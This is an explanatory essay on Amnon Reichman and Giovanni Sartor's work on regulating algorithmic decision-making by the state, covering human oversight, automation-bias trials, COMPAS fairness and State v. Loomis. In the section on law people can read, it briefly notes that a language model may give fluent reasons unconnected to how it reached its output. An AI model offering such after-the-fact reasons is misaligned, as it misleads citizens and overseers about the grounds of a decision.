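# Amnon Reichman on regulating algorithmic decision-making by the state

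## Amnon Reichman's work and the ways a state uses algorithms

Amnon Reichman is a professor of constitutional and administrative law at the University of Haifa in Israel. He studies how public bodies and courts use computer systems, and what the law should require of them. Tax offices and social security agencies worked by exact rules and sums long before computers, and for decades computers mostly did the same sums faster. But a computer can now derive its own criteria from old records, so a person may lose a benefit or stay in prison on grounds that no legislature wrote down. Reichman asks how much of this a state may do, and who must remain answerable for it.

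Reichman came to technology from public law. The University of Haifa's page *Amnon Reichman* lists degrees from the Hebrew University, Berkeley and Toronto, and a clerkship with the Israeli Supreme Court judge Aharon Barak. Reichman's work on algorithms refers to Barak's writing on proportionality, the test of whether a limit on a right is justified. Most of the older publications concern human dignity, free expression and judicial review. Two lines of research connect this background to computers. One is the administration of courts, which Reichman was already studying in 2008 with a comparison of caseloads in 17 states. It includes *From a Panacea to a Panopticon* (2020), an article with Yair Sagy and Shlomi Balaban about the computer system that manages Israel's courts. The other is cyber law, where Reichman and E. Haber published an article in 2020 on the different roles a state plays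 in cyberspace.

Reichman also used to direct Haifa's Center for Cyber, Law and Policy, which the university set up with the Israeli National Cyber Directorate, a government body. *Welcome to The Center for Cyber Law & Policy*, the center's own account, says its researchers treat cybersecurity as a legal and social problem as well as a technical one, and study topics including AI and biometric identification. By 2025 the center's director was Irit Hadar, a professor of computer and information science, according to her Falling Walls speaker profile, *Irit Hadar*.

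According to the European University Institute's page *Amnon Reichman*, he is a visiting fellow in Florence whose newer work includes several projects on attempts to amend Israel's basic laws in favour of the governing coalition. Other projects cover what the rise of AI models means for legal theory, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technologies under relaxed rules. Israel has been setting up sandboxes sector by sector, as Cahane and Sierra (2025) document in *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel*.

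### The book and the chapter

Reichman's main text on AI is *Algorithms and Regulation* (Reichman and Sartor, 2021), a chapter of some fifty pages written with Giovanni Sartor, a professor of legal informatics at Bologna and at the European University Institute. It covers what happens when a government adopts machine learning, in which a computer builds a predictive model from data instead of receiving all its rules in advance.

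The chapter appears in *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, an open-access book from Cambridge University Press, and both its authors were among the book's six editors. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues gathered the book's sixteen chapters from a research group of the International Association of Constitutional Law, which held its first conference in Florence in 2019. In the introduction, they worry that constitutional law developed around a single danger, the abuse of public power within a national territory, which lawyers trusted courts to contain by reviewing what the government had done. That arrangement now looks shaky to them because companies also hold power over rights, jurisdictional boundaries are shifting, and the older procedures may not catch a violation in time. They think the solution is either to bring digital platforms under constitutional law or to rethink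 how constitutional and private law fit together, including the state's duty to regulate.

Part I of the book covers fundamental rights and democratic values, with the use of algorithms in justice, policing and welfare as the main source of problems. Part II covers regulation and policy, and Part III the responsibilities of private companies. Reichman and Sartor's chapter opens Part II, and its emphasis differs slightly from the introduction's. It discusses the regulation of industry towards the end, but most of it is about the need to watch the state now that it has these new tools. The state is also supposed to regulate everyone else's use of them, and Reichman and Sartor expect its roles as user and regulator to conflict.

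### What a state does with algorithms

Reichman and Sartor define an algorithm as a sequence of exact instructions that a competent human or machine can follow without fresh thinking, so it does not have to involve a computer. The word comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Persian scholar whose algebra book was used to divide inheritances, so the connection with law is old. Much of tax and social security law is algorithmic in this sense, because the agency applies a formula to facts that other rules oblige people to submit.

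For a long time computers did little to change this. Programmers could automate a procedure only if people had already spelled it out. Developers of expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from a store of hand-written rules, struggled because they had to write down everything relevant in advance, including common sense. Some of these systems worked well for tax and social security, but elsewhere they mostly disappointed. Machine learning removed that requirement, and governments began using algorithms in areas where nobody could have written the rules.

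Reichman and Sartor sort those parts by the capacity in which the state is acting. As a direct actor, the state fights wars, sends out police patrols, and manages its own staff and supplies. A predictive policing system serves the state in this capacity by estimating where and when crimes are likely, so that a commander can send officers there. As an administrator, the state carries out existing schemes by granting licences, levying fines, collecting taxes or paying subsidies. As a rule-maker, it devises and enacts policies. The same prediction can be useful in more than one capacity. An estimate of who will reoffend matters both to a judge deciding whether to release a prisoner and to a ministry reconsidering its release policy.

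One kind of algorithm they name is the application algorithm, which applies criteria that the law has already fixed. For example, a child benefit might pay a set sum per child and shrink once the household's income passes a certain level. A programmer can translate that statute into code without machine learning. This can reduce drudgery and make decisions more consistent, but only if the code matches the legal criteria and the facts entered are correct.

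A discretionary algorithm is a learning system that derives its own criteria from data. To detect welfare fraud, for example, an agency supplies records of old claims, and the system finds combinations of facts that were associated with fraud. An invented but typical combination might be a recent change of address and a certain kind of employer. No statute mentions that combination, and perhaps no official ever thought of it, but it now determines whose claim gets a second look. The algorithm is called discretionary because lawyers would call a person's freedom to choose such grounds discretion.

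A policy algorithm helps a government compare rules or programmes and choose among them, rather than decide an individual case. A health ministry could use one to predict who is susceptible to a disease and which of several regulatory responses would reduce it most. Reichman and Sartor note that the system helps only with the means, after somebody has settled what the ministry is trying to achieve.

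These categories overlap. "Application" and "discretionary" describe where an algorithm's criteria come from, while "policy" describes what its output is for, so a policy algorithm can also be a learning system. The distinction between application and discretionary algorithms matters most for the law, because a citizen can look up an application algorithm's criteria in a statute but may have nothing to look up for a discretionary one.

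Reichman and Sartor also include algorithms that nudge, which steer people's behaviour by influencing their attention, opinions or emotions, whether or not they notice. A regulator could divide the public into small segments and send each the message most likely to influence it. Reichman and Sartor see obvious ethical problems in this, and point out that a regulated company can use the same technique on the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

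### Prediction as filling in a blank

All these learning systems do one thing, which Reichman and Sartor, following the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, call prediction. To predict, in this sense, is to use available information to fill in missing information, which need not be about the future. For example, a program that labels an X-ray with a probable disease is predicting, even though the patient is already ill.

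A learning algorithm can work from a table in which each row is a past case. Most columns hold known facts about the case, called predictors, and the last column holds the target, which is the answer to be predicted. In a table about parole, the predictors might be age and criminal record, and the target whether the person committed another crime. The algorithm uses these rows to build a model of how the predictors correlate with the target. When a new row has a blank last column, the model fills in the likely entry. If the people most similar to a new prisoner reoffended, the model will output a high risk of reoffending.

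This is supervised learning, the most common method. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and adjusts according to a score, so somebody must decide beforehand what counts as success. In unsupervised learning, the data has no answer column, and the software groups similar cases. Reichman and Sartor imagine a set of bail cases in which everyone had assumed that injuries were linked to weapons, but they turn out to be linked to drugs instead. Such a finding could inform bail policy.

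Whatever the method, the model contains only correlations, with no information about why they exist. But because its predictions take few resources to make, Reichman and Sartor expect that machines will take over some predictions that people now make, and that agencies will make far more predictions and collect far more data to do so.

### From a prediction to a decision

A person or a rule has to turn a prediction, such as a 35% risk, into a yes-or-no decision. Reichman and Sartor describe several ways of doing this, and the differences are easiest to see by following a single case through each.

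Suppose an agency pays emergency grants to people at serious risk of losing their homes. An applicant with a part-time job and one child is two months behind on the rent. The agency has a model built from the records of earlier applicants who received no grant, including whether they lost their homes within six months. The model gives this applicant a 35% probability of losing their home in that time.

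In the most familiar arrangement, a human decides. An official sees the figure, reads the file and grants or refuses. The official makes the value choice case by case, judging how bad a one-in-three risk is, how much the child matters and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The official can also consider facts missing from the table, such as a landlord's promise to wait. Reichman and Sartor wrote in 2021 that no machine could weigh values against one another in this way. Such statements quickly become outdated, but little of their argument depends on this one, because they regard leaving the decision to a human as itself a normative choice, which people would still have to make even with better software.

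Alternatively, the agency can program the system with a fixed threshold, so that it pays whenever the risk is 40% or higher. The system then refuses the applicant, whose risk is 35%, without any official opening the file. Whoever chose the threshold made a value judgment. Reichman and Sartor say that the normative decision lies in this earlier choice, and that they would expect humans to make it.

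Choosing the threshold means judging how bad losing a home is compared with the expense of a grant, and few people would call that a technical setting if they saw it written out. The arithmetic, which is not in their chapter, is simple. If a grant costs C, losing a home does harm H in the same units, and a grant always prevents the loss, then paying is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the applicant will otherwise lose the home. That is the same as p being greater than C/H. A threshold of 40% therefore treats a lost home as two and a half times as bad as the expense of one grant. At 30% the ratio is about three and a third, and our applicant gets the money.

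The threshold also combines two of the earlier categories. "Pay at 40% or above" is a plain application rule, like those in the tax code, but the percentage it uses comes from a discretionary algorithm. Even if an agency published the full rule, the applicant would still not know what produced the 35%.

In another variant, people set only the goal and the system learns how to reach it. The agency might tell the system to minimise recorded evictions within the budget and let it work out which grants do that. The agency makes its value choice when it selects that measure. The problem, which Reichman and Sartor illustrate with online advertising, is that a single measurable quantity has to stand in for all the values involved. Advertisers get clicks, whatever the effect on fairness or consumers' interests. In the housing case, a family that leaves quietly to sleep on a relative's floor never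 appears in the eviction records, so a grant to that family would not lower the number the system is set to minimise.

Finally, the system can imitate past human decisions. The last column of the table then records whom officials approved instead of who lost a home, and the model predicts what an official would have done with this application. If officials refused most of the applicants who resemble this one, the system outputs a refusal. The output still depends on value choices, but officials made them across thousands of old files, without this applicant in mind. Whoever chose to copy those decisions has endorsed all of these choices, probably without reading the files.

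Reichman and Sartor explain that a system may have to learn from the past decisions of officials and judges because law often offers nothing better to learn from. A doctor's diagnosis can be checked against whether the patient recovers. Some legal predictions can be checked too, such as whether a defendant on bail will turn up in court, although even those records may reflect social inequities. But no later event shows whether a judge was right that a will was valid or that a statute had a particular meaning. In such cases the system has to learn from earlier decisions, and it picks up their biases along with their good sense.

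Predictive justice also works by imitation, using past decisions to forecast how a judge or official will decide a new case or to suggest a decision. Whether the output is a forecast or a suggestion depends on who reads it. A prediction that a judge will grant bail is information about the judge when the defendant's lawyer reads it, but closer to advice when the judge reads it before ruling.

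## Why Reichman wants human judgment kept in official decisions

A system that copies past decisions does well as long as each new case resembles the old ones in every way that matters. Reichman's defense of human judgment begins with the people whose cases differ. It combines an old argument about legal rules with a more controversial one about who may use the power of the state.

### Rules and their exceptions

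*Algorithms and Regulation* starts from debates among legal theorists that predate computers. In 1908 the American Roscoe Pound attacked "mechanical jurisprudence", the automatic application of statutes and precedents, because it would separate the law from citizens' sense of fair play. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal philosopher, thought that a legal norm never fully settles an individual case. It sets a frame within which whoever applies it must still choose. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart, more cautiously, thought that the words of a rule usually give an answer in the typical cases legislators had in mind, but that unforeseen cases eventually arise in which someone has to choose between competing interests.

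Reichman and Sartor conclude that law contains not only rules but also standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably, and values, such as dignity. Nobody can write out in advance everything these standards and values require. They apply so broadly that almost every case under a rule also falls under some standard or value, and there is rarely a further rule about which takes priority.

Even a clearly worded rule has a purpose, and applying it means asking whether that purpose calls for an exception. Suppose a statute pays child benefit to "a parent or legal guardian". The applicant is a grandmother who has raised a child since the mother disappeared but never went to court to become the guardian, so the wording excludes her. If the legislature wanted the money to reach whoever is raising the child, refusing her defeats that purpose. But the legislature may have wanted a court order as a safeguard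 against fraud. Reichman and Sartor don't think the exception should always be granted, but they want a person to consider it. They see this discretion as part of what makes law worthy of moral respect.

They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Following written instructions uses the slow kind, which people have little of, so nobody can recognise a face or invent an analogy by working through a list of steps. This doesn't show that a machine can't, and they don't quite claim that no algorithm could ever do the job.

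### What machines could not do in 2021

Reichman and Sartor described even the most advanced predictive systems of 2021 as capable only of "blind thought", an idea they trace to Leibniz, which means manipulating words without grasping what they stand for. A translation program matched phrases in one language to phrases in another, and a program that forecast appeals matched patterns of text to outcomes, but neither understood what the text was about. Reichman and Sartor found it hard to imagine an algorithm that could handle the tension between a rule and its exception.

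This is badly outdated as an account of what software can do. Given the child-benefit statute, a general-purpose language model in late 2026 can work out the scheme's purpose, identify the grandmother's problem and argue both for and against an exception. Philosophers can still deny that the model understands any of it, but if the worry was that no machine would spot the exception, it is now much weaker.

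It remains a good objection to much of the software officials actually use. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most tools for predicting crime still appear to rest on older statistical methods. Such a tool uses a handful of recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, and leaves out everything else about the person. And even if a model can argue both sides of the grandmother's claim, the question of who should decide between them remains open.

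### Why a competent machine would not be enough

Reichman and Sartor's other claim is about legitimacy. They say the rule of law would require a human in or over the loop even if a machine passed a "legal Turing Test", meaning that nobody could distinguish it from a competent human decision-maker.

Reichman and Sartor's reasons start with the purpose of the rule of law, which they think is to guard against whim, arbitrariness and corrupt self-interest. It is often contrasted with the rule of men, but they don't take it to mean a government without people. It needs people to make rules deliberately, for reasons they can state, and other people to apply those rules with the same care. An automated process may remove the whim, but it also removes the moral agent, who can tell right from wrong and answer for the decision.

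Human judgment matters most when a decision is wrong. Every system of collective decisions harms some people by mistake, and Reichman and Sartor think we can tolerate this from one another because we share a sense of what it is like to suffer from such a mistake. A machine has no such sense, so its errors are harder to justify to the people they harm, even if it makes fewer.

They qualify this slightly, saying the demand for moral agents holds "at least so long as" algorithms still produce some errors. They define error broadly, to include any decision that fits the law's purposes badly or conflicts with its underlying values. No real system is likely to avoid all such errors, so the qualification makes little practical difference.

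I̵t is an odd argument in one respect.

Reichman and Sartor cite no evidence that people find human error easier to bear, and the grandmother may take little comfort from the empathy of an official who spent forty seconds on her file. The argument is more convincing as a moral claim than as a psychological one. She can demand a reason from the official, who can feel ashamed, apologise or lose the job. But if the machine makes fewer mistakes, keeping the official means more people suffer from mistakes. Reichman and Sartor accept this extra harm without saying how much would be too much.

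Reichman and Sartor make a similar argument about proportionality. To apply that test, a court asks whether a measure serves its goal, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the harm clearly outweighs the benefit. Reichman and Sartor think this is hard to code because the data is often unreliable, the causes are unclear and nobody has agreed on numbers for "clearly outweighs". They would let algorithms help by finding gaps in the data or suggesting milder measures, but want a moral agent capable of empathy to make the final decision. A human judge has no agreed numbers either, so the difficulty of coding the test shows only that the weighing involves a choice for which somebody should be responsible, not that a judge will get it right.

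### The case that machines decide better

Reichman and Sartor raise the objection that people are bad at making official decisions. They cite Kahneman's observation that simple formulas often beat human intuition, even at assessing other humans.

A 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues lends some support to this reply. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the law allowed the judges in the study to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be rearrested. Courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, which helped the researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut either crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, with smaller racial disparities.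 Even a model that only imitated the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their habits without their inconsistency.

Not every formula performs this well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a comparison in which a common American risk tool misclassified more defendants than judges did when setting cash bail. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points.

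Bail also suits machines about as well as any decision could, because we can often check the prediction against later events, which we can't do with a judgment about whether the grandmother deserved an exception. The bail study is a good reason to let machines make predictions, but it provides little evidence about who should interpret a statute.

Reichman and Sartor also report a related argument about fairness by Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, who say that a biased system should be compared with the biased official it replaces, and that an agency can adjust software more precisely than it can adjust people. Reichman and Sartor agree that a state has to compare the two, but they want the comparison to include people's ability to recognise and remedy past wrongs, which is hard to score. In their argument about legitimacy, they already accept that the machine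 may make fewer errors, so better error rates alone can't refute that argument.

Some lawyers doubt that any of this calls for a special rule about machines. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that existing American administrative law could accommodate machine learning. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, thinks English public law can control these systems if it becomes more nuanced about technical matters. Williams also points out that human officials are influenced by hunches, prejudice and even their football team's results.

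Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, is also cautiously optimistic. Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, expects automation to serve the rule of law in one respect, by applying rules more consistently. But English law already forbids an authority to "fetter" its discretion by binding itself so tightly to a policy that it won't consider an exceptional case, which is close to Reichman and Sartor's point about exceptions. This version of the optimistic view also still relies on a human, since Sales suggests that where an authority can't explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and make a human official take it again.

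### When a machine may decide alone

Reichman and Sartor do allow some decisions to run almost entirely by machine. They consider this compatible with the rule of law, "to date", only when all of these conditions hold:

- The decision is a highly technical application of a clearly defined norm.
- The matter is relatively minor.
- The data in the particular case is fairly straightforward and verifiable.
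- The person can appeal, perhaps to another machine at first but ultimately to a human.

A speeding fine can meet all of these conditions. A camera records a car at 63 km/h where the limit is 50, the fine is small, anyone can check the photograph, and the driver can appeal. Machine learning has a limited role here, such as recognising the car or the driver in the picture. Reichman and Sartor see a similar role for it in flagging possible tax fraud.

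The grandmother's claim fails most of the conditions. The wording of the statute is clear enough, but it isn't clear whether its purpose covers her. She may need the money to pay her rent. Somebody probably has to talk to the family to find out who is really raising the child.

The speeding case could need an exception too, if the driver was rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital. The conditions can't rule out such cases, but they keep the harm from a missed exception fairly small and give the driver a way to correct it. Correction helps only people who appeal, which is a good reason to keep the stakes low.

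It is less clear how this fits the chapter's conclusion, where Reichman and Sartor demand a human in the loop, or at least over it, in every public use of AI, since nobody approves each speeding fine. Whether the two conflict depends largely on what "over the loop" means, which they don't define. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, one on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. By that definition, an official who sets the camera's tolerance and checks the monthly figures is over the loop, so there is no conflict.

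But then the demand is weak, because a person who sees only monthly figures would never hear about the grandmother. Reichman and Sartor partly address this by saying that human involvement should increase with the need for empathy, value judgments and the handling of exceptions. That is sensible, and it means that someone has to read the file on her claim.

### Whether human oversight works

Reading the file may not help if the official then does whatever the computer suggests. Psychologists call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Officials might also follow the computer selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe.

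Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the studies reporting it used online crowd workers, on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, so trials with working officials are more informative.

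For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial in a Colorado county's child protection service. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, predicting the chance that the service would remove the child from home within two years. They couldn't see scores for the other households. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and about 170 workers took part.

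The score summarised a family's history and did not reflect the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law required an investigation. The workers had practised on examples like this before the trial so that they wouldn't decide by the score alone.

Workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions. Hospitalisations for injury fell by 29% among children whose scores workers could see, while the overall rate of investigation did not change. Based on their notes, this may be because workers paid more attention to what was new in the call when the history was already summarised. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the tool did at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone, though that estimate is imprecise. They chose the subsample for the hospital results after planning the study, but report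 that the full sample gives similar results.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found something similar in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, which covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence of wider racial disparities.

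Results from courts are less encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in 1,891 cases. The court followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time and made no fewer errors than it did without the score. Grimon and Mills note that the trial covered only one judge. Across the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override algorithmic recommendations and see no sign that judges rely on them too much. But some overrides look selective. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

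Reichman and Sartor want overseers trained in how scores can sway them. Some evidence supports this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the public, although cadets differ from the public in more ways than their training.

The Colorado trial is the best evidence here for Reichman's position, but it tested a demanding kind of oversight, in which six people discussed every case until they agreed. An agency that buys software to save on salaries is unlikely to pay for that, and the trial gives no reason to think that one supervisor watching a dashboard would do as well.

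### Law that people can read

Reichman and Sartor also worry about how a state that relies on AI would communicate with its citizens. Today, states mostly do this in words. A person can read a rule and obey it, break it and take the consequences, or campaign against it. Reichman and Sartor value this because it treats citizens as free agents who can reason about what the state wants from them.

A state could instead steer people by design, making an act impossible or inconvenient rather than forbidding it. It could require cars that won't start in certain conditions, or choose a default setting that few people change. It could also target rewards at individuals without explaining why. Some of this is harmless. Governments have built speed bumps for decades, and drivers can see the bump and read the speed limit on a sign. With other kinds of steering, people may not notice the design or know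 its purpose.

The other possibility is that people would still receive instructions, but without the rules behind them. Reichman and Sartor compare this to a driver who follows a GPS turn by turn and never sees the map. The system tells citizens what to do to serve some policy goal, but they can't judge whether the goal or the instructions make sense. Reichman and Sartor also discuss "personalised law", in which AI would give each person a rule to match their predicted traits, such as a higher speed limit for a skilful driver. They call the idea highly speculative, but it would leave people with far fewer common rules to argue about.

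They argue that the state must keep expressing its norms in human language, and that the human interpretation of those norms must be the standard for judging what AI systems do. Language models make that standard more important. A 2026 system could easily attach fluent reasons to every instruction, but those reasons might have little to do with how it reached its output. Citizens would still need a public rule to check the instruction against.

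Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, support much of this. They argue that giving people reasons is part of respecting their agency, and that public life becomes harder to understand as agencies rely more on predictions nobody can explain. But they think a large enough gain in accuracy or efficiency can outweigh these harms, whereas Reichman and Sartor call norms in human language essential. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also exempt predictions that a person can verify independently, such as a face match from a photograph. This exemption would permit the speeding camera for much the same reasons as Reichman and Sartor's own conditions.

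## Rights, explanations and limits on the state's use of data

A state that relies on learning systems can also infringe people's rights. *Algorithms and Regulation* names four that are at risk: human dignity, due process, privacy and equality.

The applicant for a housing grant, to whom the agency's model gave a 35% chance of losing their home, could complain on four grounds. If no official ever considers the case, the state harms the applicant's dignity by treating them as a set of data points, when a person deserves reasons and a decision from another moral agent. If nobody can explain what produced the 35%, the applicant can't contest it, which is a failure of due process. If the agency feeds the model bank records that the applicant handed over for another purpose, it invades their privacy. And if families from one minority more often leave their homes without a recorded eviction, the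 agency may refuse them grants more often, even though nobody set out to discriminate.

Consent does little to protect privacy here. Reichman and Sartor point out that most online services, including public ones, don't let people pay money instead of giving up their data. People agree without knowing what their data is worth.

Even an accurate prediction can make inequality worse. Someone predicted to fall ill or do badly at school may have to pay more for insurance or be refused a university place, when the same prediction could have been used to help them. So Reichman and Sartor want agencies to look for causes they can change, as well as for people who are likely to fail.

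### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* and checked which defendants the police arrested for a new crime within two years. It counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

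| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, the tool had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving low scores to 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

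Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied by comparing defendants by score rather than by outcome. Among people rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. A high score therefore indicated roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups, and on this view the tool was fair.

Reichman and Sartor loosely describe ProPublica's measure as the share of all black people whom the tool wrongly classified as likely to reoffend. That calculation would give 22% for black people and 14% for white people. ProPublica's figures of 45% and 23% are shares of the people in each group who did not reoffend, and the dispute is about which denominator to use.

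Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows why. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

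In group A, the tool flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 don't. The group has 50 people in total who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In group B, the tool flags 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend and 8 don't. That group has 80 people who don't reoffend, so the rate is 10%. In both groups 60% of the people flagged reoffend, but someone who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

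The general formula is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses. If p differs between groups while PPV stays the same, FPR and FNR can't both match. To bring group A's false alarms down to 10% without changing what a flag means, the tool would have to miss 85% of that group's reoffenders. Only a perfect predictor avoids the conflict.

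Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, because better software won't remove this problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ties the choice to what the prediction is used for. A false positive in a detention decision jails someone who would not have offended, so equal false-positive rates matter most there. When a flag only triggers a further review, the cases a tool misses may matter more. This seems right, but if an agency equalises error rates by setting a separate threshold for each racial group, two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their race.

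The proof also takes the reoffending rates as given. ProPublica could count only new arrests, and if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour. So Chouldechova's result explains ProPublica's numbers without showing that the tool is fair.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had kept 998 reoffenders whom they had not followed for a full two years, while correctly dropping non-reoffenders followed for less than two years. This raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% and distorted the predictive values. But it did not change the false-positive rates and barely changed the false-negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

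### What the Wisconsin court allowed

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a legal challenge to the use of COMPAS in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

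Eric Loomis argued that his risk score violated due process. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check its accuracy. The score also described a group of similar offenders instead of him, and it took his gender into account.

The court rejected all of Loomis's arguments. It reasoned that he could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the entry for twelve previous arrests. It accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals, but thought a judge could still weigh the score alongside other facts. It also found that including gender made predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge relied on his gender.

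The court's answer on secrecy is the weakest part of its ruling in State v. Loomis. Loomis could confirm that he had twelve arrests, but he couldn't find out how much weight the formula gave them or argue that it was too much. Nobody could show him that the formula worked in Wisconsin either, because nobody had finished testing it on the state's population.

The court limited how judges may use the score, though Reichman and Sartor summarise the ruling as leaving the judge to decide what weight the score deserves. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies suggest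 it overrates the risk of minority offenders.

These limits are weaker than they look. Judges often send people to prison because they have decided that those people can't live safely in the community, so a score that may inform that decision will also influence who goes to prison. The sentencing judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court relied on that statement, although it is hard to check. The warnings advise caution but include no guidance on how far a judge should discount a score of 9 out of 10.

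### What counts as an explanation

COMPAS was opaque partly because a company kept it secret, and a court order or a purchasing contract could fix that. But a neural network's developers can publish every number in the model and still be unable to explain, in terms a person can follow, why it rejected a particular application.

Researchers in "explainable AI" try to produce reasons for algorithmic decisions. Reichman and Sartor ask what kind of reasons people want. A plain account may leave out most of what happened, while a scientific one may make sense only to specialists. An explanation can cover the whole model or one decision. It can trace the actual process or be built afterwards from facts that fit the result, though the second kind can mislead.

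For public decisions, they lean towards arguing that the explanation must be a legal one, in which an official shows that the decision rests on grounds the law accepts. The housing applicant might get a letter saying that the scheme covers people at serious risk of homelessness and that two months of arrears with a steady income does not meet that test, and explaining how to appeal. A list of ten thousand model weights would be more complete but would not help the applicant.

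The legal explanation has to give the agency's actual reason. If the agency refused the grant because of a 35% score, and someone then found a clause in the statute to justify the refusal, the letter is false even if it is legally sound. Reichman and Sartor warn about misleading explanations in general but don't say how a court would detect this kind. The obvious safeguard is to give the court, or an expert it appoints, the technical record that the applicant doesn't need.

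Reichman and Sartor answer the objection that human decisions are opaque too by arguing that the law requires reasons because no one knows what went through an official's mind. Officials who know they will have to explain a decision look for grounds they can defend. The argument is good, but it applies only to people. Software won't behave better because someone will question it, so the pressure has to be on whoever bought it and decided to use it.

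Reichman and Sartor also take seriously the arguments against too much transparency. Reporting every small calculation can make the reason that mattered hard to find. Full disclosure can expose other people's data, and developers may invest less if they must reveal their methods. This last concern is weaker when the customer is a state, which can make disclosure a condition of the contract and pay more for it if necessary.

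Their objection to personal scores would apply even to a score that came with a perfect explanation. They argue that people in a liberal democracy write their own life stories and can change direction. A score that follows someone from one office to the next fixes what others expect of that person and takes away some of their dignity. They don't propose a ban, because they accept that society might then lose much of what AI can offer. They want people to be able to understand and contest a score, and they want limits on where anyone may use it.

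Their extreme case is China's social credit system, which they describe as producing a trustworthiness score for every citizen. But China has never had a single national score of this kind, and most of the system consists of blacklists and records of whether companies and individuals have complied with regulations. The worry about agencies sharing scores doesn't depend on this example, since a reoffending score that stays in a bail file does less harm than one that a housing office can also see.

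### Keeping state data apart

Whether the housing office can see a given record depends on how the state stores its data. There is a decent case for one central database. Reichman and Sartor acknowledge that it is easier to guard, that a single log can record every access, and that agencies would contradict each other less often. Errors would be more likely to be noticed, because more officials and citizens would see them.

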